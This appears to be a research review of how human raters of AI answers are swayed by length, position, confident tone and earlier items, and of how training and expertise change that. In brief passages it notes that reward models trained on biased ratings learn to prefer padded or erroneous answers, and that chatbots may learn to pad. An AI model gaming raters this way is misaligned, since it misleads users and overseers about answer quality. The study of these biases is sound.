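If a run of long answers moved a rater's ideal length from 100 words to 200, she would go from preferring the short answer to preferring the long one just as strongly. The same reasoning applies to polish. A table may look helpful to someone who has just read plain paragraphs, and excessive to someone who has just read five answers with tables.

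A response that the rater remembers from the previous pair could also act as a third option. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment by Eickhoff in which seeing a third document changed how raters judged the first two, although he designed the screens to bring out such effects.

Earlier material may also change how closely people read. In Bing's search logs, Shokouhi and colleagues found that people who left their first result within 15 seconds of clicking it also left the second within 15 seconds 46% more often than chance would predict. Much of this must come from searches that returned only poor results. But the time people spent on the same page also differed according to whether they had clicked another result first. If a poor pair makes a rater skim the next one, her quality weight falls for reasons unrelated to that next pair.

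The gambler's fallacy could affect which side a rater picks. A rater who has picked the left response four times in a row may feel that the right one is due, much as raters in the event ordering task avoided repeating a label. If responses are assigned to sides at random, this habit only adds noise and doesn't favour any kind of response.

None of these experiments controlled what raters saw before a pairwise comparison. Companies could look for such effects in the same randomly ordered records that would help them study fatigue, by fitting this equation:

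```
log-odds of picking A = a·dq + b·dc + h·(dc·m)
```

Here dc is the difference in length within the present pair, and m is the length of the responses in the previous pair relative to that rater's average. Random order makes m unrelated to which of the present responses is better. If h differs from zero, the previous pair has changed how strongly length affects the choice. A long pair also takes more effort to read, which might make the next choice noisier, so the company would again need some pairs with a known difference in quality.

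### Why each rater needs a separate order

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every rater the items in a different random order. Suppose the previous item shifts each score by 0.05 standard deviations, up or down. If 15 raters share one order, all their scores for a given item shift in the same direction, and the average is wrong by 0.05. If each rater has a different order, some scores shift up and others down, and the typical error in the average falls to 0.05/√15, or about 0.013. With three raters, the typical error is 0.029, which matters for projects like Nvidia's that collect only three to five judgements per pair.

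Separate orders would also have settled the main doubt about the tweet study by Beck and colleagues, in which a batch always ended with the same tweet.

Comparisons between whole systems are safer than scores for single items, even when raters see the items in the same order. If each system's translations appear at random places, the effects of good and bad neighbours balance out over a large sample. Someone could still manipulate the result by always placing a rival's output after a bad translation. The score of any one translation also remains biased, which is a problem for researchers who study individual errors or train automatic scoring tools on single sentences.

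Even when raters see the items in separate orders, each label is still influenced by the items that rater saw before it, so no single label becomes more accurate. In the Estonian project every rater had her own order, and Gailit and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the disagreement between raters. Hidden repeats give a rough upper limit on how often the surrounding items can change a label. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the two raters saw 80 items twice; one kept the same label for 61 of them and the other for 67. Different surrounding items could explain some of the changes, but so could any other source of inconsistency.

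Shuffling a batch changes only the order of its items, so if every answer is long, raters still judge long answers after other long answers. Thomas and colleagues therefore advise mixing different searches in one session, so that the documents are clearly different and raters come closer to judging each on its own merits. For AI responses, that would mean mixing prompts, systems and lengths. Mixing adds fact-checking work, however, because a rater who judges ten answers to the same question in a row has to check the facts only once.

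## Training, care and experience at rating

A developer who cannot change raters' working conditions can still choose different raters. Two experiments from 2023 compared crowdworkers with "experts", and the experts noticed many more factual errors. The experts in one experiment had master's degrees and those in the other were the researchers themselves, but neither group had special knowledge of the questions. They may have done better because they read well, took longer or cared more about the result. A developer would need to know which before deciding whether to hire different people or pay the same people to slow down.

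### What "expert" can mean

People can count as experts because they know the subject, are well educated, have practised rating or habitually check facts. Studies often combine several of these. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking AI models, researchers chose experts for their education, professional work and skill with language models, then trained them on examples of how to score a text, with short written guidance for difficult cases. If these raters resisted a cue better than crowdworkers did, any part of their background or training could be the reason.

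*Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of machine translation, comes closer to separating training from the other factors. Its 35 professional translators and 82 other raters received the same training materials, but only the translators had to pass a test in editing translations. The translators spent a median of 14 minutes on each segment of text, compared with a median of 5 for the others. A comparison of the two groups' labels would therefore reflect selection and time spent as well as profession.

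Published descriptions of rating tasks often omit the details needed to separate these factors. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers frequently reported the raters' expertise but often omitted their training, especially when the labels were used to evaluate AI models. For example, a paper may report that its raters had doctorates but not whether they had done the task before.

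### Flawed answers to general questions

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, ran one of the few experiments that deliberately vary both length and accuracy. They chose 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and left out mathematics, coding and creative writing so that raters would need no special knowledge. The language model GPT-4 wrote 12 kinds of answer to each question. Some were correct, some contained factual errors and some contained spelling or grammatical mistakes, and each type came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The researchers then read all the answers and corrected those that lacked the intended flaws.

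The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. A rater would have to read this advice to reject it, but would not need medical training.

Two groups compared the answers in pairs and could also declare a tie:

- The crowd consisted of 377 crowdworkers in the United States, each with more than 5,000 completed jobs and a success rate of at least 99%. They made 5,280 comparisons, which covered every pairing of the 12 kinds of answer, on all 40 questions, with each answer shown once in each position.
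- The paper's "experts" were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They judged 200 of the same pairs, ten each, and took about two minutes per pair.

Both groups had the same instructions. The crowdworkers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but reading two 100-word answers takes about 48 seconds at an ordinary pace, so the delay did not guarantee that they read both. The crowdworkers may well have had more practice at online labeling than the graduates. The graduates' known advantages are their education and perhaps the time they took.

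Wu and Aji summarised the choices with Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each kind of answer starts at 1,000 points, then gains or loses points after every comparison. The formula for the expected score of A against B, with a tie worth half a win, is:

```
expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) - R(A)) / 400))
```

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.

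| Kind of answer | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Graduates, long | Graduates, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

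Among the long answers, major factual errors lowered ratings by 66 points with the crowd and 270 with the graduates. In a direct comparison, the correct answer would have an expected score of 59% with the crowd and 83% with the graduates. Bad grammar lowered the ratings of long answers by 76 points with the crowd, slightly more than major errors did, and by 54 with the graduates.

The graduates favored longer answers at least as much as the crowd did. Averaged over the six types of answer, the longer version led by 93 points with the crowd and 154 with the graduates, which correspond to expected scores of 63% and 71%.

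Even so, length would mislead the graduates less often, because they gave much more weight to facts. The crowd rated a long answer with major errors above a short correct one, by 1025 to 970, while the graduates rated the short correct answer higher, by 1029 to 892. A reward model trained on the crowd's choices would learn to score an answer with three major errors above a correct one that is 50 words shorter.

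### How far the ratings can be trusted

In the two-weight model, the ratio b/a is about 1.4 for the crowd and 0.6 for the graduates, if one unit of quality is avoiding major errors and one unit of the cue is being the longer version. Less noise among the graduates could not produce this difference alone, because their weight on length was about 1.7 times the crowd's, while their weight on major errors was about four times the crowd's.

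The graduates' and the crowd's choices were not equally noisy, so it is impossible to say whether the graduates liked length more than the crowd did. If the graduates' choices contained half as much noise as the crowd's, their preference for length would be 77 points on the crowd's scale, compared with the crowd's own 93. They would still give facts about twice as much weight as the crowd did.

The graduates' sample is also small. Each kind of answer appeared in about 33 of their comparisons and 880 of the crowd's. If all the judgements were independent, the margin of error on the graduates' 154-point preference for longer answers would be about 70 points, so their preference may be no stronger than the crowd's. There is better evidence that the graduates penalised factual errors more heavily. Averaged over long and short answers, major errors lowered scores by 50 points with the crowd and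 234 with the graduates, and the 184-point difference exceeds its margin of error of about 120. Both margins are probably wider in reality, because each graduate judged ten pairs and the same questions recurred.

The small sample also means that the table probably understates how far apart the graduates placed the answers. Every kind of answer starts at 1,000 points, and about 33 comparisons move it only roughly four-fifths of the way to its eventual rating. The understatement is about the same for facts and length.

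Wu and Aji themselves conclude that the graduates showed the least length bias. They base this on the raw choices, sorted by which answer had more words. GPT-4, acting as a judge, showed the most bias in those choices. The ratings may give a different impression because the graduates declared more ties. For example, if the crowd chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs and the shorter one in 32%, with 10% ties, the longer answer would score 63%, counting each tie as half a win. If the graduates chose the longer answer in only 52% of pairs and the shorter one in 14%, with 34% ties, it would score 69%. The graduates would have chosen the longer answer less often but still given it a bigger advantage.

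Longer answers may also deserve some of that advantage. A correct answer of 100 words usually contains more useful advice than one of 50, and judges were asked to consider level of detail among other qualities. The preference for longer answers is therefore not purely a presentation effect in either group.

The graduates had a position bias towards the second answer. The paper's introduction describes the crowdworkers as almost unbiased about order, but its analysis reports that they had a "distinct and notable preference" for the first answer. If the analysis is right, education and care did not remove position bias but were associated with the opposite one. Hurried raters might take the first acceptable answer, and careful raters might favour the answer they have just read, but the experiment did not test either explanation.

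Position cannot have distorted the crowd's ratings much, because every pair appeared in both orders. The graduates saw only a sample of the pairs, so some kinds of answer may have appeared second more often than others and gained a few points that way.

Crowdworkers and graduates both put the long correct answer first on average, but they often disagreed on individual pairs. Cohen's kappa between the two groups was 0.08, barely above the agreement expected by chance.

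Wu and Aji ran the experiment in 2023 and published it in conference proceedings in 2025. It is still useful because they planted the errors themselves. Its main weakness is that the graduates differed from the crowdworkers in several ways. The crowdworkers might also have noticed the Floga error if they had spent two minutes on each pair.

### Errors in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They asked five AI models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to tell the models to respond either authoritatively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they did not. Other instructions varied how complex the language was, and some answers had no added instruction.

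One group of crowdworkers marked seven kinds of error in the answers, including factual errors. A second group scored overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers sounded, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. The researchers then labeled 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates, and called these labels "expert", in quotation marks. They specialized in language technology, and one of the example questions was how to make sloe gin, so their advantage over the crowdworkers was probably that they took more care, not that they knew more about the topics.

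| Instruction to the model | Factual errors marked by the crowd | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd marked fewer answers as wrong when the tone was more assertive, while the researchers marked more. The crowd marked cautious answers as wrong at over half the researchers' rate, but assertive answers at less than a tenth of it. The crowd also missed more cases in which an assertive answer misrepresented information in the request. More complex language did not similarly affect how often the crowd marked factual errors.

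These percentages exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24%. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be false. The instruction therefore changed the content as well as the tone, so the researchers needed their own labels.

Those labels are few. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The change in the gap between researchers and crowdworkers is more important. The gap grows from 5.4 percentage points for cautious answers to 22.3 for assertive ones, an increase of a little over twice its standard error. This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that assertiveness makes crowdworkers miss errors.

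In a related experiment by the same team, the pairs sometimes included a response to a different prompt, and raters scored it below the other response more than 97% of the time. The crowdworkers were therefore not clicking at random, but this doesn't show that they verified the answers, because noticing that an answer is about the wrong subject takes much less work than checking its facts. Raters were told to use Wikipedia or Google when marking errors. They earned £0.60 per pair, which came to a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read the request, which could include a whole news article, and check two answers for seven kinds of error.

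Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in the responses to the wrong prompt, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. The team suspects that raters form an early opinion of a response and then find errors that fit it. A confident tone could similarly create a good first impression that makes checking seem unnecessary.

### When the expert is also the answer key

The experiment by Hosking and colleagues cannot show whether the researchers resisted the assertive tone, because it treats their labels as the truth and so counts none of them as mistakes. To see how this can hide a bias, suppose that 30 of 100 cautious answers and 30 of 100 assertive answers contain a factual error.

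| | Errors present | Experts find | Crowd finds | Crowd appears to miss | Crowd really misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 | 27 | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Assertive | 30 | 21 | 6 | 15 | 24 |

When the experts' ratings are the standard, the crowd appears to miss six more errors if the tone is assertive. The crowd actually misses 12 more and the experts miss six more, so the study would underestimate the crowd's bias by half and fail to detect the experts' bias. Experts who distrust confident answers might instead mark some true claims as false, which would make the crowd seem more gullible than it is.

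Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. They also could not have been completely blind to the condition, because a reader can recognise an assertive answer from its wording.

Adding more experts helps only partly. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three of the researchers, all with a background in communication, each made 1,050 judgements. They mostly agreed, but not always, and the paper concludes that researchers should not treat expert labels as ground truth. Instead, it uses the experts' agreement with one another as a benchmark for how well crowdworkers or AI models agree with the experts' median. This is a fairer standard for difficult judgements, but three experts who share a preference for warm or confident wording would agree closely and still be biased.

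Researchers can test experts better by planting the errors, as Wu and Aji did, or by changing only a plainly irrelevant cue, such as position. If raters change their verdict when the same two answers swap sides, they have a position bias, regardless of which answer is better.

### Left and right at Bing

Thomas and colleagues used this method in two tests of search results at Microsoft. In the first, 1,000 untrained crowdworkers compared two versions of the same results page, one with a normal white background and one with a bright green background that made the text hard to read. Half the raters saw the green page on the left, and half saw it on the right. When it was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

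In the second test, raters experienced at the task made about 50,000 judgements on some 5,000 ordinary pairs of results pages. Each pair appeared five times in each arrangement. Being on the left increased a page's share of preferences by about 2%, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03).

The paper's summary gives the range of the effect as 2% to 51%, but the 51% is a relative increase, from 21% to 32%. The 2% seems to be relative too, because its test statistic (χ² = 4.92) fits raters choosing the left page 50.5% of the time and the right page 49.5%. If so, moving a page to the left raised its chance of being chosen by 11 percentage points among novices and one point among experienced raters.

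Thomas and colleagues attribute the difference to the raters, which is plausible but uncertain because the two groups saw different material. In the two-weight model, position matters most when the two options are about equally good. Ordinary results pages are probably closer in quality than a readable page and an unreadable one, so the experienced raters had the harder pairs and still showed the smaller effect. This strengthens the case that experience reduces the effect. But a few novices may have found the strange green page amusing or misunderstood what they were supposed to compare.

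Experience may not have taught the raters to resist position, either. If 11% of the novices always clicked on the left without looking, and the rest ignored position, the result would be exactly 32% and 21%. Tests and audits could remove most such people from an experienced group, and the effect would shrink even if no individual had improved. A company would have to follow the same people from their first week of work to find out whether raters learn to resist position. Thomas and colleagues expect less-trained workers to show the other biases they found at Bing more strongly, such as those due to the time of day, but they did not measure this.

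The difference between selection and learning affects which remedy will work. A screening test on the first day can remove the effect if it comes from a few careless people. If nearly everyone has a slight bias, screening won't help, and the company has to swap the sides or change how people rate.

### What a few minutes of training can do

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested whether brief training changes what raters pay attention to. Crowdworkers read five short texts and judged whether a person or an AI model had written each one. Without training, they were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was the newer GPT-3, which is no better than guessing.

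In 150 comments from people who had read GPT-3's texts, 47% of the reasons for judging a text to be human or machine-written concerned form, such as spelling, style and tone, and only 25% concerned content. The rest were about what machines can or can't do. Raters also contradicted one another, with some citing spelling mistakes as proof of a human writer and others as proof of a machine.

The team then recruited 1,170 new raters and gave them one of three kinds of training before the same task with GPT-3:

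- Instructions named repetition and factual errors as useful signs, and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. Accuracy was 52%.
- Examples let raters practise on three texts, with the right answer and an explanation after each guess. Accuracy was 55%.
- Comparisons showed each of those examples beside a text from the other kind of writer. Accuracy was 53%.

Only the examples improved accuracy significantly. Most of the gain came from stories, where accuracy rose from 48% to 57%, but the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The untrained group came from the earlier experiment, so differences between the two groups of recruits may also have contributed to the gain.

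Training with examples changed the reasons raters gave much more than it changed their accuracy. Comments about form fell to 33% and comments about content rose to 50%. Raters may have started to rely more on content, or they may only have learned which reasons sound good. The stockings experiment showed that people cannot always report what influenced them. Raters also became more confident, with the share of "definitely" answers rising from about 50% to 65%, an increase almost three times the gain in accuracy.

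Of the three, the plain warning about style is most like telling raters of AI answers to ignore length, and it achieved little. However, these raters were guessing who wrote a text rather than judging its quality. Paying attention to content helps with that task only if the content differs, and GPT-3's stories may have contained few revealing mistakes. A warning might work better when one answer contains a clear factual error.

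Longer practice seems to help more. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites research on people who used language models for writing every day. They identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and pointed to specific features of the text. These people chose to use the models, so they may have differed from other readers before they had any practice.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning participants to one of two kinds of practice. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which one the person had written. Each participant judged 17 randomly chosen pairs, plus three attention checks. One group learned their results only at the end. The other group learned them after every pair, but received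 no advice about what to look for.

Immediate feedback improved participants' accuracy and made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. It also helped correct their initial false beliefs about AI writing, including that its style would be rigid. Without feedback, participants made the most errors when they felt most certain. Practice alone may therefore leave raters relying on a mistaken rule, because they don't find out when it fails.

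A rater who treats length as a sign of accuracy might learn from feedback in the same way. One difficulty is that the better of two helpful responses is often a matter of opinion, unlike whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Feedback based on the majority's choice would reward a rater for sharing the majority's bias. Practice pairs would therefore need a planted fault, such as the missing step in the sticking-door example.

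Second, raters can learn a new bias from feedback. If the longer answer is wrong in every practice pair, raters can get full marks by always choosing the shorter one. On new pairs of equal quality, a rater who chose the longer answer 73% of the time before the practice might choose it 27% of the time afterwards, as the cue weight changes from 1 to −1. To prevent this, the longer answer should be better in half the practice pairs, as in the proposed fatigue experiment.

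## Knowledge of the subject being judged

The graduates and researchers who noticed more errors than crowdworkers were not domain experts, so their results don't show what professional knowledge of a subject would add. Experts do seem to judge content better than lay raters, which might leave them less reliant on its appearance. But they also have preferences about style, and most comparisons with lay raters did not separate those preferences from judgments of content.

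### The argument from checking

The case for experts rests on three premises:

1. An expert knows enough to tell whether an answer's content is right.
2. She uses that knowledge while she rates.
3. Raters rely on length, tone and layout only as a substitute for judging the content.

If all three hold, a superficial cue should sway an expert less than a layperson. To see why, suppose a rater estimates the difference in quality between two answers by combining what she finds when she checks them with what the cue leads her to expect:

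```
estimate = w·(finding) + (1 - w)·k·(cue),   where w = t² / (t² + s²)
```

Here s² is the variance of the errors in her checking, k is the quality she expects from one unit of the cue, and t² is the variance of quality among pairs with the same cue difference. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, this weighting is the most accurate way to combine her check with the cue. Her quality weight is w and her cue weight is (1 − w)k, so the ratio b/a is k·s²/t². She therefore relies less on the cue when her checking is more accurate.

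The table uses made-up values, with t² = 1 and k = 0.5.

| Rater | s² | Quality weight | Cue weight | b/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 3 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Expert who checks | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Expert who skims | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Expert who checks but also likes long answers | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The layperson's reliance on length is reasonable. If longer answers are usually better, length is useful evidence, and it misleads her only when a chatbot has learned to pad its answers. The third premise does not hold for the last expert. She checks answers as well as anyone, but her fixed liking for length makes her about as easy to sway as the expert who skims.

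### How well experts judge content

Professional translators provide some of the best evidence that specialists see differences other people miss. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected scores for ten German versions of 1,418 short passages of English news. Seven versions came from machine translation systems, two were ordinary human translations, and one was a human translation that linguists had reworded as much as they could. A crowd of 276 people and six professional translators scored the versions from 0 to 6, and both groups could see the surrounding document.

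| Version | Crowd | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human translations (average of two) | 5.26 | 5.03 |
| Reworded human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Machine translations (average of seven) | 5.00 | 3.68 |

The professionals rated the ordinary human translations 1.35 points higher than the machine translations, while the crowd rated them only about a quarter of a point higher. In Chinese-to-English translation, the crowd gave its highest score to a machine system, but the professionals ranked the two human translations highest.

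The reworded version comes close to testing style alone, because its phrasing is freer but its meaning should be the same. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. The scores only partly support this. Rewording lowered the crowd's scores by 0.22 points and the professionals' by 0.71, but the professionals also reacted more strongly to everything else. As a share of the gap between human and machine translations, the drop was about 0.85 for the crowd and 0.53 for the professionals. If the crowd's ratings were merely noisier, the two shares would be the same, so the professionals do seem to have been less swayed by phrasing. However, the crowd's differences are so small that its share is uncertain.

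The rewording may also have harmed the content. A separate group of professionals, who marked individual errors, gave the reworded version 1.41 penalty points per passage, against an average of 0.83 for the ordinary human translations. Raters' professional background did not always help the reworded version, which came last of the ten in the official ratings from the competition that supplied the texts. The raters for German in that competition were researchers and translators, not crowdworkers.

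Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, compared two professional translators with three researchers in language technology. All five ranked three English translations of 299 Chinese sentences, one by a person and two by machines. The team converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system. The human translation led the better machine translation by 1.05 points among the translators and by 0.38 among the researchers. The lead among the researchers was not statistically significant.

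The better machine led the weaker one by 4.66 points with the translators and 3.21 with the researchers. The gap between the two machines was therefore about 1.5 times as large with the translators as with the researchers, but the gap between human and machine texts was 2.7 times as large. Noisier ratings from the researchers can't alone explain this, because more noise would have reduced both gaps by the same factor. Translation expertise is a plausible reason, but all three researchers were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the translators was a native speaker of English and may have noticed awkward English more easily. With five raters, such personal differences matter a lot.

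Even professionals can check only the text they are shown. In another experiment by Läubli and colleagues, professional translators judged which of two translations better preserved the meaning. When they saw single sentences, they preferred the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%. The machine translated one event's name as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next, a mistake that is much harder to notice when the sentences appear separately.

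Checking also takes time that experts may not spend. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 specialists in seven fields to choose between paragraph-length answers to questions from online forums. The specialists reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues typically took about two minutes, which left little time to look anything up.

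An expert's knowledge also has limits within her own field. Xu and colleagues required their specialists to have at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in a broad field such as biology or history. A biologist who studies plants may know little more than an interested layperson about why men go bald, which was one of the questions. Each specialist judged only questions from her own field, so the results don't show how quickly the advantage fades outside it.

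### When experts favour the longer answer

The specialists' written reasons suggest that they did use their knowledge of the subject. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these reasons with 50 from crowdworkers who had rated WebGPT, an earlier question-answering system from OpenAI. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided the specialists' choice 12 times and the crowdworkers' choice six times. One specialist pointed out that both answers about baldness had left out genetics, which a rater who didn't already know about that cause would be unlikely to notice, even when reading carefully.

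Crowdworkers gave conciseness or specific detail as the deciding factor more often than specialists did. Both groups gave ease of understanding most often, and at equal rates. The specialists' reasons were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention accuracy.

The choices themselves fit less well with the argument that raters who can check the facts are less swayed by presentation. The specialists chose the longer answer in 68% of 129 pairs. The WebGPT crowdworkers, who could not check the facts, chose it in 52% of pairs that included a human answer and 57% of pairs written entirely by models.

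This does not show that the specialists were more biased, because the two groups judged different answers to different questions. If the longer answer in the specialists' pairs was usually more complete, someone who rewarded completeness and ignored length would still usually choose it. In history, where the human answers averaged 356 words, the longest of any field, the specialists preferred them to the model's in 75.6% of judgements. To test whether length itself influenced the historians, Xu and colleagues would have needed longer versions of the same answers with no extra information.

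The evidence from law and computing is limited. One lawyer and one computing specialist each compared ten human answers with the model's. The lawyer preferred the model's answer nine times and the computing specialist six times, but these are too few choices to draw conclusions about either profession. The larger study of lawyers by Yang and colleagues did not fully separate length from quality either.

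### Experts' own tastes in style

In fiction, specialists can react to style more strongly than other readers do. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, paired excerpts by people with excerpts by AI models, all imitating well-known authors. The trained readers were 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, and the general readers were 516 college graduates recruited through Prolific. Neither group knew who had written each excerpt.

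Some AI excerpts came from ordinary models given instructions and samples of the author's work. Others came from versions of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) on the author's complete works.

| Share choosing the AI excerpt | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, ordinary model | 27% | 57% |
| Better writing, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, ordinary model | 29% | 51% |
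| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

The paper reports the rates for the fine-tuned models directly. The other rates are converted from its odds ratios, using the relation between odds ratios and rates found in the fine-tuned models.

The general readers agreed with one another about writing quality barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained readers, for the ordinary models). Yet 57% of their choices favoured the ordinary models' writing, which noise can't explain because it only moves choices towards an even split. The two groups must have either valued or noticed different things.

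Fine-tuning also shifted the trained readers' judgments of writing quality more, by about 1.3 in log-odds compared with about 0.5 for the general readers. Results from a program that detects AI writing help to explain the difference. The program classed 97% of the ordinary models' excerpts as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned models' excerpts. The more strongly it classed an ordinary model's excerpt as AI-written, the less likely trained readers were to choose it, while general readers showed no such aversion. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of this link among the trained readers.

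If AI mannerisms count as a superficial cue, the trained readers had the larger cue weight, though it worked against the AI. Whether they should count is debatable, since marking down a cliché is reasonable in literary prose, even though a cliché doesn't make a medical answer less accurate. However, some trained readers may have guessed that a machine wrote a text and rejected it for that reason. The trained readers had also written the human excerpts. None of them judged their own work, but they judged the work of colleagues with similar training, whose taste they probably shared.

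The experiment does not isolate style either, because the fine-tuned models wrote new excerpts, which changed the content along with the mannerisms. These excerpts also covered only 30 of the 50 authors.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes a similar division among 101 readers of fiction, including critics, students and lay readers. The team used their ratings in five datasets to estimate how much each reader's preferences depended on 17 features of the text. One cluster of readers, mainly non-experts, prioritized readability and rich wording, while the other, mainly experts, valued the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in sentiment. The estimates come from existing texts in which many features vary together, but they suggest that lay readers and experts attend to different aspects of a story.

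Readers without professional training can also have strong stylistic preferences. The subtitle of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, "Depends on Who's Judging", refers to a difference between people and an AI judge. The study's seven human readers were undergraduates in English and psychology, and it had no professional group for comparison. Across 60 pairs of stories, the readers tended to prefer a reasoning model's story more when its sentences were shorter than the rival story's (r = −0.59).

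That correlation is probably too high. The seven readers' overall preferences agreed so little (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.038, where 0 is chance) that their combined vote is mostly noise. Even a feature that explained everything their preferences had in common should correlate with that vote at only about 0.5. The models also differed in many ways besides sentence length, and the team found no such association among the 20 pairs from the DeepSeek models. The readers may have liked short sentences, or something else about the stories that had them.

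### Different standards and bias

Experts and lay raters could prefer different answers because their needs differ, because lay raters overlook flaws, or because the experts are biased. For example, a joiner might prefer an answer about a sticking door that explains how to plane the edge and which sealant to use, while a homeowner might prefer one that says only where to sand. Both could be choosing well for their own purposes. But if the homeowner picks a padded answer because she hasn't noticed that it omits the step of finding where the door rubs, she has made a mistake by her own standard.

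Recent medical studies have found several gaps of this sort. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three AI models' answers to questions written as a patient might ask them. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and hardly distinguished between them. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. Complete answers are often harder to read, so this does not necessarily mean that the laypeople preferred poor answers. Among Gemini's answers, they trusted those that physicians rated as more accurate.

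*Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) reports that people without a medical background rated simplified answers about diabetes 4.78 out of 5 for ease of understanding, while people with one rated them 3.50. Both groups trusted the answers about equally. The authors suggest that clinically trained readers may find simplified answers short on information, which would mean that the two groups applied different standards. But these ratings are hard to reconcile with the overall average of 4.76, which would mean that the medical group supplied only one or two of the 49 ratings, although it made up half of the ten participants.

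Rephrased answers provide a better test because they can change the style while keeping the advice the same. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), rephrased answers received nearly the highest possible ratings for patient trust and emotional tone, but experts rated them no higher than the physicians' own answers. If the rephrasing left the advice unchanged, patients responded to the new style and experts did not, as the argument from checking predicts. However, the expert panel was small, and experts judged accuracy and precision, while the patient ratings covered trust and tone. The high trust ratings might reflect bias, because warmth is no evidence that the advice is right. The high tone ratings do not, because a warmer answer does have a better tone.

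Other medical studies measure a presentation cue, such as length, without varying it. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) reports that AI answers about glucose monitoring scored 0.5 to 1.1 points higher than clinicians' answers on six qualities, including accuracy and empathy. The team found no evidence that word count explained the lead. Among the clinicians' answers, each extra 100 words was associated with an empathy score about 0.24 points lower. Longer answers may have differed in other ways, so the analysis does not show how raters would respond to a padded version of the same answer.

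Research on emotional support shows why the experts' standard is not always the right one. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, crowdworkers and three experts rated the same conversations on 21 questions, such as whether a reply validated the other person's feelings. The paper measured agreement with weighted kappa, which treats a large disagreement as worse than a small one. The median was 0.33 between the crowd and the experts, compared with 0.58 among the experts. The paper's discussion gives the first figure as 0.20, but its table of results supports 0.33.

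The crowd gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions. Weighted kappa counts this generosity as disagreement, although the generosity would cancel out if raters compared two replies. Some differences went beyond generosity. In 48% of the conversations where the experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker read it as validating or understanding. The experts thought one such reply, which began "Yea, we all wish things were different", brushed aside the person's trouble.

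The researchers had ratings on nine questions from the people who had asked for support. On six of these questions, the crowd agreed with those people better than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. If the aim is to make someone feel understood, that person's view is good evidence, and the experts may have been applying a theory that the recipients did not share. The researchers suggest another explanation, that recipients and crowdworkers both inflated their ratings out of politeness, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence about the replies. The researchers did not vary the wording of a reply while keeping its substance, so the study can't show whether kind phrasing misled the crowd.

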